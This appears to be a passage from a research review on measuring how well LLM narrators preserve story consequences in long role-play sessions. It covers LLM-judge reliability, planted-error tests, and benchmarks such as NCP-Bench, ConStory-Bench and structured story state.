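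Showing the second judge the report could bias its verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave judges of AI agents' work misleading cues about how well the agent had performed. On one set of database tasks, a cue that the agent had done badly overturned 61 per cent of the relevant correct verdicts, against 34 per cent for a cue that it had done well. The negative cue also had the stronger effect on three of the other four datasets. On the remaining one, a set of software tasks, the negative cue overturned 21 per cent and the positive cue 36 per cent. A report that begins "conflict found" is a similar negative cue. A second judge that grades the passage without seeing the report gives more independent confirmation, and a person can settle the disagreements.

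The confirming check can also only raise scores, because it can remove false reports of failure but cannot find failures that the first judge missed. This suits NCP-Bench, where the aim is to avoid ending a run unfairly. For Edda's sessions, where the grades are averaged, the tester should also send a random sample of the "honoured" passages for a second opinion.

### How well judges agree with people

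Judges are fairly reliable when they check stated facts against a list. Ma and colleagues had three models judge sessions narrated by GPT-4o-mini, and the three found fact conflicts in 60, 64 and 67 per cent of runs. A reader would draw much the same conclusion about facts from any of these judges, although the judges may not have flagged the same replies. The judges differed more on conflicts with rules of the plot (26, 32 and 41 per cent).

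Human experts then reviewed 100 final results and disputed four. All four were fact conflicts that the experts considered false alarms, roughly 6 per cent of the fact conflicts found. They involved borderline changes in the state of the world or in what a character knew. This is a good result, with two reservations. Nearly all the runs had ended in a reported conflict, so the review mostly tested for false alarms and provided little evidence about conflicts the judge had missed. Persistence tests are also full of borderline changes of state, because consequences such as an injured hand or a friend's anger fade gradually.

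Judging whether a reply makes use of the past is harder. Researchers usually measure agreement on such questions with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which they agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. In MemReal-Bench the judge agreed with the majority of ten human annotators on 80 per cent of 60 replies. With chance agreement at about 50 per cent, this gives a kappa of 0.60.

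| Study | Question for the graders | Items | People with one another | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Does the reply make use of the memory? | 60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Jia and colleagues | Is the answer to a direct question correct? | 30 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Sumida and colleagues | Does the reply show memory of the topic? | 56 | 0.57 | 0.43 and 0.21 |
| Sumida and colleagues | Does the reply contain a given fact? | 316 | 0.70 | 0.62 and 0.65 |

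People agree less about use than about facts, which limits how much agreement can be expected from a judge. In MemReal-Bench, the judge agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. However, the sample was only 60 replies, so a measured agreement of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 70 to 90 per cent.

The results in *MemUse* are less encouraging. The judge and the two human graders gave positive verdicts at almost the same rate (52 per cent for the judge, 55 and 52 for the people), but often to different replies. A judge like this could estimate the average rate fairly well and still be unreliable on a single reply, such as whether Tobin's answer on turn 42 honours the lie.

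Sumida and colleagues also show that results depend heavily on where a grader draws the line. Their original two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.19 on the question of use, because one said yes to 72 per cent of replies and the other to 23 per cent. The higher figure in the table comes from a later round with two new annotators. Judges vary too. On identical replies from GPT-4.1-mini, a strict judge gave 25.4 per cent a positive verdict and a lenient one gave 76.1 per cent. For replies from the stronger GPT-5.4, the figures were 49.5 and 84.3 per cent. Both judges ranked GPT-5.4 higher, but the GPT-4.1-mini narrator could be reported as honouring either a quarter or three-quarters of its consequences, depending on the judge.

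The judge in *MemUse* had to say whether a reply demonstrated memory of the topic. Sumida and colleagues gave it no definition or examples because they wanted a reader's overall impression. Jia and colleagues supplied a written criterion for each item and got better agreement. The two studies differ in too many other ways to credit the criterion alone, but the difference in agreement is a reason to give graders sample passages for every grade, as in the table for turn 38. It is also a reason to use the same judge for every narrator and distance, and to put little weight on the absolute score.

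### Planting errors to test the judge

Measuring a judge's agreement with human graders on a sample that mixes early and late turns doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate on both. If its accuracy changes over a session, that can look like a change in the narrator.

Wan and Chen tested whether a judge model misses contradictions when the two statements are far apart. They inserted pairs of contradictory statements into stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words written by their own system. The later statement was always in the part of the story that the judge had to check, and the earlier one was anywhere from right before that part to the opening chapter, up to 101,000 words away. Each pair contained a unique marker, so software could tell whether the judge had found the contradiction by searching its report for the marker. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 contradictions and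 put 119 in the right category, and distance made no measurable difference.

An earlier and weaker judge had done much worse. The share of contradictions it detected fell from 93 per cent in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53 per cent in those of 50,000 to 100,000. If a narrator contradicted its story in 40 per cent of cases in both short and long sessions, that judge would report failures in 37 per cent of cases in the short sessions and 21 per cent in the long ones, and the narrator would seem to improve with length.

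The stronger judge instead reported too many errors. Wan and Chen also inserted 24 pairs of statements consistent with each other, and the judge reported a quarter of them as the type of contradiction under test. It reported 79 per cent as an error of some type, mostly a shift in style, which the inserted text may really have caused. It also listed each genuine contradiction under about four types of error on average, so a raw count of its reports would overstate the number of errors.

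None of the six harmless pairs in the shortest stories produced a false alarm of the targeted type, compared with two of six at each of the three longer lengths. These numbers are far too small to establish a trend. But if false alarms did become more common with length, a narrator that was equally consistent at every length would appear less consistent in longer stories.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let *s* be the share of real failures that the judge reports and *f* the share of sound passages that it wrongly reports as failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge will report

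r = s·p + f·(1 − p), and so p = (r − f) / (s − f)

A rise in the judge's false alarms can look like a decline in persistence. In an invented example, the judge reports failures in 30 per cent of checks near turn 40 and 44 per cent on turn 158. Tests with planted passages show that it catches 95 per cent of real failures at both points, but its false alarm rate rises from 5 per cent to 25 per cent. Correcting for these errors gives failure rates of 28 per cent near turn 40 and 27 per cent on turn 158.

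For Edda's session, the tester would write passages whose correct grades are already known for the scenes near turns 40 and 80 and on turn 158, insert them into real transcripts at those points, and have the judge grade them along with everything else. The set also needs harmless passages, such as one where Edda carries a lantern in her right hand. Some of the failures should be subtle, such as a villager who follows Edda over the wall a little too willingly. Wan and Chen warn that their planted contradictions were explicit and conspicuous, so near-perfect detection of them shows little about how well a judge catches subtler ones.

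Planted passages can also expose faulty instructions. Wan and Chen instructed their judge to report only errors that appeared after a marker in the text. On 20 short stories without any marker, it found about 38 per cent of the errors that a manual review had confirmed across both versions. With the same model and stories but every chapter marked, it found about 91 per cent, and roughly the same proportion of its reports were correct.

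### Are judges lenient about softened outcomes?

Measuring softening requires a judge that can tell a proper setback from a token one. "Your hand throbs, but you reach the loft" mentions Edda's injury, but the injury doesn't affect the outcome. A careless judge might count the mention as proof that the injury mattered. Nobody seems to have tested judges on softened story outcomes, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of work.

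*OSReward* (2026) finds that most judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer are too lenient. Wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections by three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges, and the most common error for every judge tested is accepting an incomplete task. The judges rely much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tend to miss failed runs that end with a claim of success. Narration can likewise talk about pain while the injury has no effect on the plot. Judges would probably be too lenient with such narration, though a ledger entry stating what the injury rules out should help.

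Telling the judge to be strict may lower every narrator's score without making it easier to tell firm narrators from soft ones. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), giving judges a strict role lowered average scores by 0.75 points on Korean essays and 0.61 on text summaries, but its effect on how they ranked the texts was uncertain. A lenient role barely changed the scores.

Measuring the leniency is more useful. The tester can write three versions of each planted passage, with the injury having its full effect, having half its effect, or only being mentioned, and check whether the judge tells them apart. The set should also include matching good events, such as a charm that ought to strengthen Edda's grip but barely helps. A judge that is equally lenient about good and bad consequences distorts a measure of softening less than one that is lenient only about injuries. Suppose a narrator weakens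 half of all bad consequences and a fifth of good ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the judge passes 40 per cent of the weakened injuries as fully honoured but only 10 per cent of the weakened good fortune, the measured rates will be 30 and 18 per cent, and the gap will shrink to 12 points.

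## Experiments with simulated players

No published experiment does everything that Edda's script does, but NCP-Bench, which Ma and colleagues published in August 2026, comes closest. NCP stands for "narrative commitment preservation", and the benchmark measures how long a narrator can run a story before contradicting something already settled. A simulated player makes trouble and a judge watches for the narrator's first mistake, but the benchmark doesn't plant any injuries or debts.

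In each of the 100 film settings, such as *Iron Man* or *Casino Royale*, the player takes the part of one character. A ledger lists what is true at the start, about 17 facts per film, including negative ones such as that Tony Stark has not begun building any armour. A reference plot lists about 15 steps in order. Each film also has about 12 commitments, which are fixed rules for how the story may develop and come in three kinds:

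- An invariant must stay true for a stated part of the story. For example, the player remains undercover until someone exposes them.
- An ordering rule puts one event before another, such as an alliance before the betrayal that ends it.
- An achievement is something the story has to reach, such as the player obtaining the evidence.

On each turn a player model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025), sees only the story so far and writes one action of up to 50 words. It is instructed to act as a suspicious, impatient or mischievous player who stays inside the fiction but tries to cause the narrator as much difficulty as possible. In one illustration, Stark's opening line is "I activate my Mark I armor and fly away from the desert base", although nobody has built the armour.

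The narrator replies in up to 150 words. It may block the action, but it must acknowledge the attempt and explain the outcome. The judge then looks for a conflict with the ledger, a broken commitment or a reply that ignores what the player did. A confirmed conflict ends the run. Otherwise the new facts go into the ledger and play continues, up to 100 turns. A run counts as a success only if it meets every achievement.

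### How long the narrators lasted

| Narrator | Released | Average turns | Fact conflicts | Broken commitments | Player ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 32.9 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 24.8 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 16.8 | 68% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 15.9 | 55% | 32% | 23% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | November 2025 | 7.9 | 65% | 47% | 12% |
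| Kimi-K2.5 | January 2026 | 2.9 | 66% | 54% | 11% |

The percentages are shares of each narrator's 100 runs, and a row can add up to more than 100 per cent because one reply can contain several conflicts. GPT-5.2 did best, with 42 per cent of its runs free of conflict after 20 turns. Each model played each film once, so that figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Across all six narrators, only 3.5 per cent of runs reached turn 100 without a conflict.

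Newer models did not reliably last longer. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, outlasted four models released later. This may be partly because runs last longer when less happens in them. DeepSeek-V3.2 covered 15 per cent of the plot in 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 covered 10 per cent, or about one and a half plot steps, in 33 turns. In the *Iron Man* setting, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns without getting past the first of 13 steps.

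A human author also narrated *Iron Man* against the hostile player. In one session the author reached all 13 steps in 19 turns without a conflict, and in another kept the story consistent for the full 100 turns. This was only one person and one film, but it shows that a narrator can stay consistent without stalling.

### What 42 per cent implies for each turn

If the risk of a conflict, *h*, were the same on every turn, the share of runs surviving 20 turns would be (1 − *h*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.42 gives

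*h* = 1 − 0.42^(1/20) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 per cent per turn. At that rate half of all runs would fail by turn 16, and about one in a thousand would survive a session as long as Edda's 160 turns.

The risk was probably not constant, however. A constant risk of 4.2 per cent would give an average run of about 23 turns, but GPT-5.2 averaged 33. The runs that got through the first 20 turns must have lasted longer than a constant risk predicts.

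Some films may be harder to narrate than others. In an invented example, half the films carry a risk of 10 per cent per turn and the other half 1.5 per cent. Then 43 per cent of runs survive 20 turns and the average run lasts 31, close to GPT-5.2's results. The risk across all surviving runs falls from nearly 6 per cent on the first turn to under 3 per cent on turn 21 because most of the runs with hard films have ended, even though the risk within each run stays constant.

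Other influences could raise the risk. For example, the ledger grows as the story goes on, so there is more to contradict. A survival curve cannot separate these effects, and it does not reliably predict what happens in longer sessions. Under the mixture above, between 4 and 5 per cent of runs would survive 160 turns, over forty times as many as under the constant risk.

### Contradicting facts in the prompt

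Edda's ledger stays hidden from the narrator, but NCP-Bench puts the current ledger into the narrator's prompt on every turn, along with the commitments, the current plot step and the narrator's earlier replies. Even at turn 100, those replies total no more than about 15,000 words, so the fact conflicts in the table can't have been caused by text falling out of the context window.

What remains is either a failure to recall the fact or a failure of use. Ma and colleagues never questioned the narrator outside the fiction, so their results cannot settle which. A few transcripts point towards the latter. In the *Alien* setting, the ledger placed Captain Dallas on the bridge, and the narrator had him standing in a doorway: "He's not on the bridge. He's here, waiting." The narrator evidently had the old fact to hand. (Some readers would accept this as a surprise entrance. The judge's objection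 was that nothing explained how Dallas got there.)

A case from *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* looks more like a lost consequence. The raft came through the rapids fully inflated, but in the next village it was "deflated" and someone was trying to re-inflate it, with no event in between.

### Undoing what the player did

Ma and colleagues call it "forcibly changing reality" when the narrator rewrites the story so that the player's action never happened or no longer makes sense. In *Casino Royale*, Bond runs towards security, shouting and pointing at an attendant and a driver. Although the ledger places the attendant at her counter, the narrator replies that she has vanished "as if she were never there". The driver and his car are gone too, so Bond is pointing at nothing. In *From Russia with Love*, the player sends a message announcing an attack, and the narrator has Bond delete it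 unsent.

A narrator is free to let an action fail. A guard could refuse to listen to Bond, or the message could arrive too late, but the attempt would still be part of the story and could have effects later. If the narrator erases the attempt, it can't have any. In Edda's session, a villager on turn 60 might thank her for holding the gate against the raiders. This would leave the debt and the injury unchanged but erase her flight on turn 24.

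The benchmark's instructions may be partly to blame. They make advancing the current plot step the narrator's highest priority, ahead of carrying out what the player attempts, which gives the narrator a reason to remove actions that threaten the plot. GPT-5.2, which survived longest, also had the highest share of runs with an ignored or rewritten player action.

### Cooperative players and persuasive ones

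The hostile player could have caused much of the difficulty, so Ma and colleagues reran GPT-4o-mini with a player told to be sincere and follow the story. They also tested it with HiAgent, a 2025 system that organises an agent's working memory into levels and compresses older material. GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) judged all three conditions. The figures in brackets are conflicts per 100 turns played, calculated from the published averages.

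| | Hostile player | Cooperative player | Hostile player, HiAgent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22.2 | 46.1 | 30.1 |
| Fact conflicts | 60% (2.7) | 56% (1.2) | 59% (2.0) |
| Broken commitments | 26% (1.2) | 9% (0.2) | 4% (0.1) |
| Player ignored | 13% (0.6) | 18% (0.4) | 38% (1.3) |
| Runs reaching turn 100 | 3 | 19 | 3 |

With a cooperative player, the average run doubled in length, and the narrator contradicted the ledger less than half as often per turn. The share of runs ending in a fact conflict barely changed, because the longer runs gave the narrator more turns in which to make an error.

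Ignored actions rose from 13 to 18 per cent with a cooperative player but fell per turn, so the longer runs are enough to explain the rise. Ma and colleagues suggest instead that a cooperative player gives the narrator more to acknowledge. Despite the lower rate per turn, about four in five cooperative runs ended in a conflict, and none met every achievement.

Players also influence narrators by how they word an action. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a horror game whose rules require a dice roll for risky actions. It presented each situation in four wordings, from a plain "I try to climb the wall" to a version with a bogus reason, such as that the rough bricks make the climb easy. Each of 22 models only had to decide whether the action needed a roll. On average, the models waived 9 per cent of the required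 rolls.

Bogus reasons were the most effective at causing wrong decisions. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) made the wrong decision in 8 per cent of plainly worded cases and 43 per cent of those with a bogus reason. Newer models generally made fewer errors, but the improvement was uneven from release to release. The overall error rate was 14 per cent for GPT-5 (August 2025), 18 per cent for GPT-5.4, 7 per cent for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026).

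The study tested each of these decisions separately, so it doesn't measure persistence over time, but it does show how a simulated player could spoil a persistence test. If the player added to Edda's line on turn 38 that the knots made the rope easy to climb, some narrators would let her climb it for that reason, and they would appear to have forgotten about her hand.

### A memory system that ignored the player

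HiAgent reduced broken commitments from 26 to 4 per cent of runs, but raised the share of runs in which the narrator ignored the player's action from 13 to 38 per cent. The rate per turn also doubled, so longer runs do not explain this rise. Fact conflicts barely changed, at 59 per cent.

Ma and colleagues suggest that HiAgent keeps the story's broad obligations but loses the details of what the player has just done, because it compresses concrete actions into abstract descriptions. This is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to restore the player's exact words to the prompt.

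A different design led to a similar trade-off in Clerc and colleagues' *Little Red Riding Hood* sessions. When they added a mechanism that repairs dead ends by inserting new events, the share of stories reaching their goal rose from 52 to 80 per cent, but the share of the player's proposals that the system applied unchanged fell from 44 to 27 per cent. The experiment did not measure whether consequences lasted, but both results are a reason not to judge a narrator on the plot alone. A story manager can keep its plot in order by responding less to the player, whose actions are the source of most consequences in a role-play.

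### What a first-conflict measure leaves out

NCP-Bench stops each run at the first conflict, so it can't show consequences building up, fading or returning after a lapse. The accumulation score needs several checkpoints in one session, and most NCP-Bench runs are too short to provide them.

The benchmark also doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones. The narrator took a success away from the player when it made the *Casino Royale* suspects vanish, but it may have saved Bond from a rash decision when it deleted his message. NCP-Bench counts both as conflicts, so its results are not evidence for or against softening.

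The judge looks for contradictions, so it would probably pass a reply that ignores a consequence without contradicting it, such as "Soon you are standing in the loft". The rate at which narrators ignore consequences could therefore be higher than their rate of fact conflicts, at least with a player this hostile.

*When Stories Evolve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces *WSE-bench*, a benchmark that uses newer models as narrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6, all from 2026. After each passage, the narrator offers a set of options and a fixed rule picks the player's next action, so the player neither pushes nor helps the narrator. The study produced 6,048 stories, one for each combination of 12 models, 42 starting situations and 12 narrator setups. The setups differ in whether they use separate models for the characters, a planning step and a structured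 memory.

Its consistency score also depends on the first contradiction, but it deals better with runs that stop for some other reason, such as a failure to generate text. It uses the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which keeps each run in the calculation for as long as anyone can observe it:

S(*t*) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to step *t*

Here *n* is the number of runs still going without a contradiction just before a given step, and *d* is how many of them have their first contradiction at that step. Suppose one of ten runs has its first contradiction at step 5, three others stop at step 8 for technical reasons, and one of the remaining six has its first contradiction at step 10. The estimate is 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. Treating the three stopped runs as consistent would give 0.8, and treating them as failures would give 0.5.

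The newer results give little support to the idea that larger models or added memory alone will solve the problem. Within one family of models from 2024, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones mainly produced more of the planned story and were not reliably more consistent. *When Stories Evolve* also reports that the extra planning and memory could make stories richer but did not always improve consistency, and sometimes made the runs shorter. Like NCP-Bench, it counts contradictions and does not penalise a narrator for leaving a consequence out.

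### Consequences stored as numbers

An older approach makes the narrator keep score. In RPGBENCH, from February 2025, Yu and colleagues had the model write three things in each round: a plan of which events start or end, the narration, and the new values of all the state variables. Software could then check the plan and the numbers without a judge, using two error rates for each round *t*:

ECE*ₜ* = event condition errors / events

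VUE*ₜ* = state variables updated wrongly / state variables

An event condition error occurs when an event starts although its condition isn't met, or succeeds when the game's variables should make it fail. Suppose the game tracks Tobin's trust (3), Edda's silver (5), her health and the day. In one round the model starts "Tobin lends his horse", which needs a trust of 6, and completes "Edda pays the ferryman", which costs 2 silver. Only the first event is an error, so ECE is 0.5. If the model then leaves Edda's silver at 5 when it should be 3, one of the four variables is wrong and VUE is 0.25.

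The eight models, all from 2024, varied widely in accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 77 per cent of rounds completely right, GPT-4o 69 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 per cent. Claude had the lowest rate of event condition errors, at 6 per cent, but the highest rate of wrong updates, at 31 per cent. The judge found Claude's narration the most interesting, even though its records were often wrong.

GPT-4o's share of correct rounds fell only slightly with longer play, from 69.3 per cent over 10 rounds to 66.8 per cent over 25, which implies about 65 per cent in rounds 11 to 25. The simulated player picked at random from three suggested actions, so it seldom tested the rules hard. As in *Orchestrated Reality*, nothing checks whether the prose agrees with the stored values.

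*Dungeons & Dragons* offers a partial test of whether consequences persist within a single fight. In *Setting the DC*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) play the referee, the heroes and the monsters in 27 combat scenarios, while a game engine applied the rules and worked out the results. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*, reports that models made more mistakes about health and position as the history grew. They attacked enemies who were already dead, or ignored a status effect on their own character.

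Ignoring a status effect is much like ignoring an injury. But status effects last for a battle at most, and the game engine can reject an illegal move, whereas free-prose narration has no such check. UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls* describes simulations of full campaigns as future work. Those would be more useful here, because debts and betrayals need time between fights to take effect.

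*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of this kind, has no player. The model receives a story in instalments and has to record each event in a simulated world by calling software tools. The test covers eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3. One score measures whether the required events took place, and another measures whether they took place in the right causal and time order. For example, if a courier must hand a guard a card before the guard can open a gate, a model that merely sets the gate to "open" reaches the right ending but leaves out the event that should cause it.

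The models were weakest on the causal checks, passing 68 per cent on average when the world's objects and rules were supplied and 36 per cent when they had to build everything except the map. Both scores fell from round to round at every level of difficulty.

In a separate set of tasks, the models predicted how a world would change. When they had only brief descriptions of the rules and no feedback, their accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.04 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) as they predicted further ahead. When the software returned the true changes after each action, their accuracy fell only from 0.43 to 0.39. If a game gives its narrator the current state on every turn, its records should therefore drift less. However, the NCP-Bench narrators received such a record on every turn, and the best still contradicted it in 40 per cent of its runs.

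## Checks for contradictions in long stories

The hostile player in NCP-Bench may have caused many of the narrators' mistakes. Stories that a model writes alone have no such player, and the tester can choose their length. But without a player, the model may never write a scene that tests whether an earlier consequence persists. A player can create that test, for example by having Edda try to climb a rope after her hand is crushed.

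*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, roughly the length of 40 role-play turns at 300 tokens each. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) acts as the judge. It searches each story for 19 types of error in five categories, compares passages that might conflict, and quotes its evidence.

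| Category | Error types | A lost consequence it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates; conflicting durations; being in two places at once; effects without causes; broken causal logic; abandoned plot elements | Maren's loan never comes up again |
| Characterisation | Contradictory memories; impossible knowledge; fluctuating skills; forgotten abilities | Tobin behaves as if Edda had never lied to him |
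| World and setting | Broken rules of the world; broken social norms; shifting geography | Edda deserts her post and the village doesn't react |
| Factual detail | Changed appearance; confused names; mismatched numbers | A scar vanishes, or forty silver becomes thirty |
| Style | Confused perspective; inconsistent tone; shifts in style | None |

Three of these types most closely resemble lost consequences. Contradictory memories include a character who forgets a commitment or treats an old acquaintance as a stranger. Effects without causes are outcomes, skills or possessions that appear without setup, such as money in the purse of a character who has just lost everything. Abandoned plot elements include promised confrontations that never take place and conflicts that disappear. A crushed hand that suddenly works again would probably count as a fluctuating skill.

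### Error density

Longer stories have more room for errors, so ConStory-Bench divides the number of errors *e* by the number of words *w*:

density = *e* / (*w* / 10,000)

An 8,000-word story with two errors has a density of 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A 10,000-word story with three errors has a density of 3, and an 800-word story with one error has a density of 12.5. A model's score is the average of its stories' densities, here 6.0, so a few very short stories can dominate it. Pooling the three stories would give 6 errors in 18,800 words, a density of 3.2.

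Li and colleagues tested more than 30 systems, none newer than 2025. These are some of the results:

| Model | Words per story | Errors per story | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.45 |

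GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Most models did worst when the prompt gave them only a premise. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an error density of 0.67 on those prompts and 0.39 when it continued an existing opening, a task closer to what a role-play narrator does.

The true densities are probably higher. To test the judge, Li and colleagues used 200 stories containing 1,000 planted errors. The judge made 622 reports, 550 of them correct, so it missed 45 per cent of the errors. If it performs the same on natural errors, the real densities are about 1.6 times the reported ones. Two professional web novelists found between 14 and 17 per cent of the planted errors, but they earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 in two days, so their results aren't a fair measure of what a careful reader can find.

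### Where errors occur and which occur together

Most errors concerned factual details or the timeline and plot. For most of the error types whose positions Li and colleagues measured, the original fact appeared on average 20 to 25 per cent of the way through the story, and the contradiction 34 to 49 per cent. Contradictory memories came about 25 per cent of the story after the original fact. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,300 words, or ten turns of role-play. Edda's first opportunity to use her injured hand comes 32 turns after the accident, so these distances are short for a long session.

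The clustering near the middle doesn't show that models recover towards the end. If both statements in a contradiction fell at random points, the earlier would on average come a third of the way through and the later two-thirds. The reported pairs are earlier and closer together than that. This may be because models tend to contradict recent facts, or because o4-mini misses contradictions that are late or far apart.

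Errors were also more common where the model was less certain which word to write next. In two Qwen models, this uncertainty was 12 and 19 per cent higher in passages with errors than in the stories as a whole. A system could use high uncertainty as a cue to check a passage, although correct names and numbers are also hard to predict.

Stories with more factual errors also tended to have more errors in characterisation (a correlation of 0.30), world and setting (0.26) and timeline (0.18). Style errors were unrelated to the rest. These correlations are modest and may partly come from double counting, since a judge could reasonably report Tobin's forgotten quarrel as both a contradictory memory and a break in causal logic.

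### Why density falls in very long stories

ConStory-Bench found that the number of errors rose roughly in line with length, but few of its stories were much longer than 10,000 words. Wan and Chen had a judge read complete stories of up to 100,000 words, written from 20 prompts by an early version of their system:

| Story length | Contradictions reported | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.78 |
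| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.91 |

The error density halves, but Wan and Chen attribute this to the judge, which can't list every contradiction in a whole book. The original scoring code makes the problem worse because it counts how many of the 19 error types occur at least once, so a 100,000-word story can't score above 1.9, however many errors it contains.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the texts in six datasets by length and found that judges' accuracy did not generally decline as the texts got longer. But finding every contradiction in a novel may take dozens of judgments, while deciding which of two texts is better takes only one.

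Wan and Chen fix this by keeping the part they examine the same size. They insert a marker about 10,000 words before the end, so in a 100,000-word story with 40 chapters, they examine the last four. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. Their earlier test with planted contradictions showed that this judge could find explicit ones across the whole length of a book.

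With this method, the finished version of their system had a density of about 7 at 100,000 words, so the last tenth of a book produced nearly as many reports as a whole book had before. The two versions of the system differ, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless the judge had been missing most of the errors. The method doesn't examine the middle of the book, so it can't show whether a consequence disappears there and returns by the end.

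### A structured state compared with a rolling summary

Wan and Chen used these windows to compare two ways of carrying a story forward. In both, a model writes chapter by chapter from a fixed outline, and its prompt contains none of the earlier chapters. One version relies on a rolling summary in free prose, which the model rewrites after every chapter. The other, called NSTAgent, keeps a structured state with three parts:

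- Character snapshots give each character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions, and physical or emotional condition. A new snapshot replaces the old one.
- Past events are things that have happened, are not in the outline and may matter later.
- Future requirements are open obligations, such as an unanswered question or a promised confrontation. Each stays on the list until the model marks it as resolved.

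Edda's crushed hand and Tobin's distrust would go into their snapshots, and Maren's claim to her silver would be a future requirement. The state is much like the tester's ledger, except that the model writing the story also maintains it and reads it before every chapter. At the end of one 110,700-word story, the state was 18,500 words long and held 17 characters, 153 past events and six open requirements.

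The table gives the number of reported contradictions per 10,000 words. The averages cover 100 prompts, or 50 at the greatest length.

| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, state | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
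| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the structured state made no difference at 10,000 words but reduced contradictions by 23 per cent at 100,000. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reduced them at every length, and by 39 per cent at the greatest length. Except for Luna's result at 10,000 words, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

Besides the state, NSTAgent had the advantage of tools that let the model search, reread and correct earlier chapters. The summary version lacked these tools. In DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, removing the state raised the density from 8.4 to 9.4, and removing the tools instead raised it to 9.8. Both were still below the summary version's 10.9.

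The state helped most with details that a summary tends to paraphrase. In DeepSeek's longest stories, contradictory memories and changes of appearance both fell by about half, and confused names fell by three-quarters. In one of Luna's stories, a doctor said she was born in 1961, but a later summary changed this to "approximately 1963", and the final chapters gave 6 February 1963. The summary was more than 4,000 words long by then, so it had room for the correct year.

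A structured state can also preserve a mistake. In another of Luna's stories, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane in a later chapter. The model recorded an event under the new name, and the bishop stayed Haldane for the rest of the book. Wan and Chen suggest checking each new entry against the earlier chapters, which their system doesn't do automatically.

### Density need not rise with length

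*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 20 ConStory-Bench prompts and required stories of at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words from the same models. When three recent models wrote without help, their average error density at the three lengths was 0.41, 0.44 and 0.36, so it was slightly lower in the longest stories than in the shortest. At a constant density, a story four times as long still has four times as many errors. But a constant density is a better result than that count suggests, because each new scene has more earlier facts to contradict.

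These averages rest on very few errors. One error in a 3,000-word story gives a density of about 3.3, which adds 0.17 to an average over 20 stories. Qwen3.5-Plus averaged 0.17 at the shortest length, so the judge found only one error across all 20 stories. GPT-5.4-nano's scores correspond to zero, three and two errors at the three lengths. The results show that density doesn't have to rise with length, but there are too few errors to establish a trend.

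The choice of judge affects the measured density more than any of these differences. *ConWriter* used o4-mini as its judge and reported a density of 1.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on premise-only prompts at 12,000 words. Wan and Chen's newer judge gave the same model 6.2 on the same kind of prompt at 10,000 words, even when it counted each error type only once per story. Densities from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same judge with the same instructions.

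ConWriter writes a story one scene at a time. Before each scene, it lists what must already be true, what the scene must change and what it must leave alone. It then checks the draft against this list and its record of the story, and rewrites the sentences that conflict. This cut the average density to 0.06, 0.14 and 0.17 at the three lengths, so the benefit shrank as the stories got longer.

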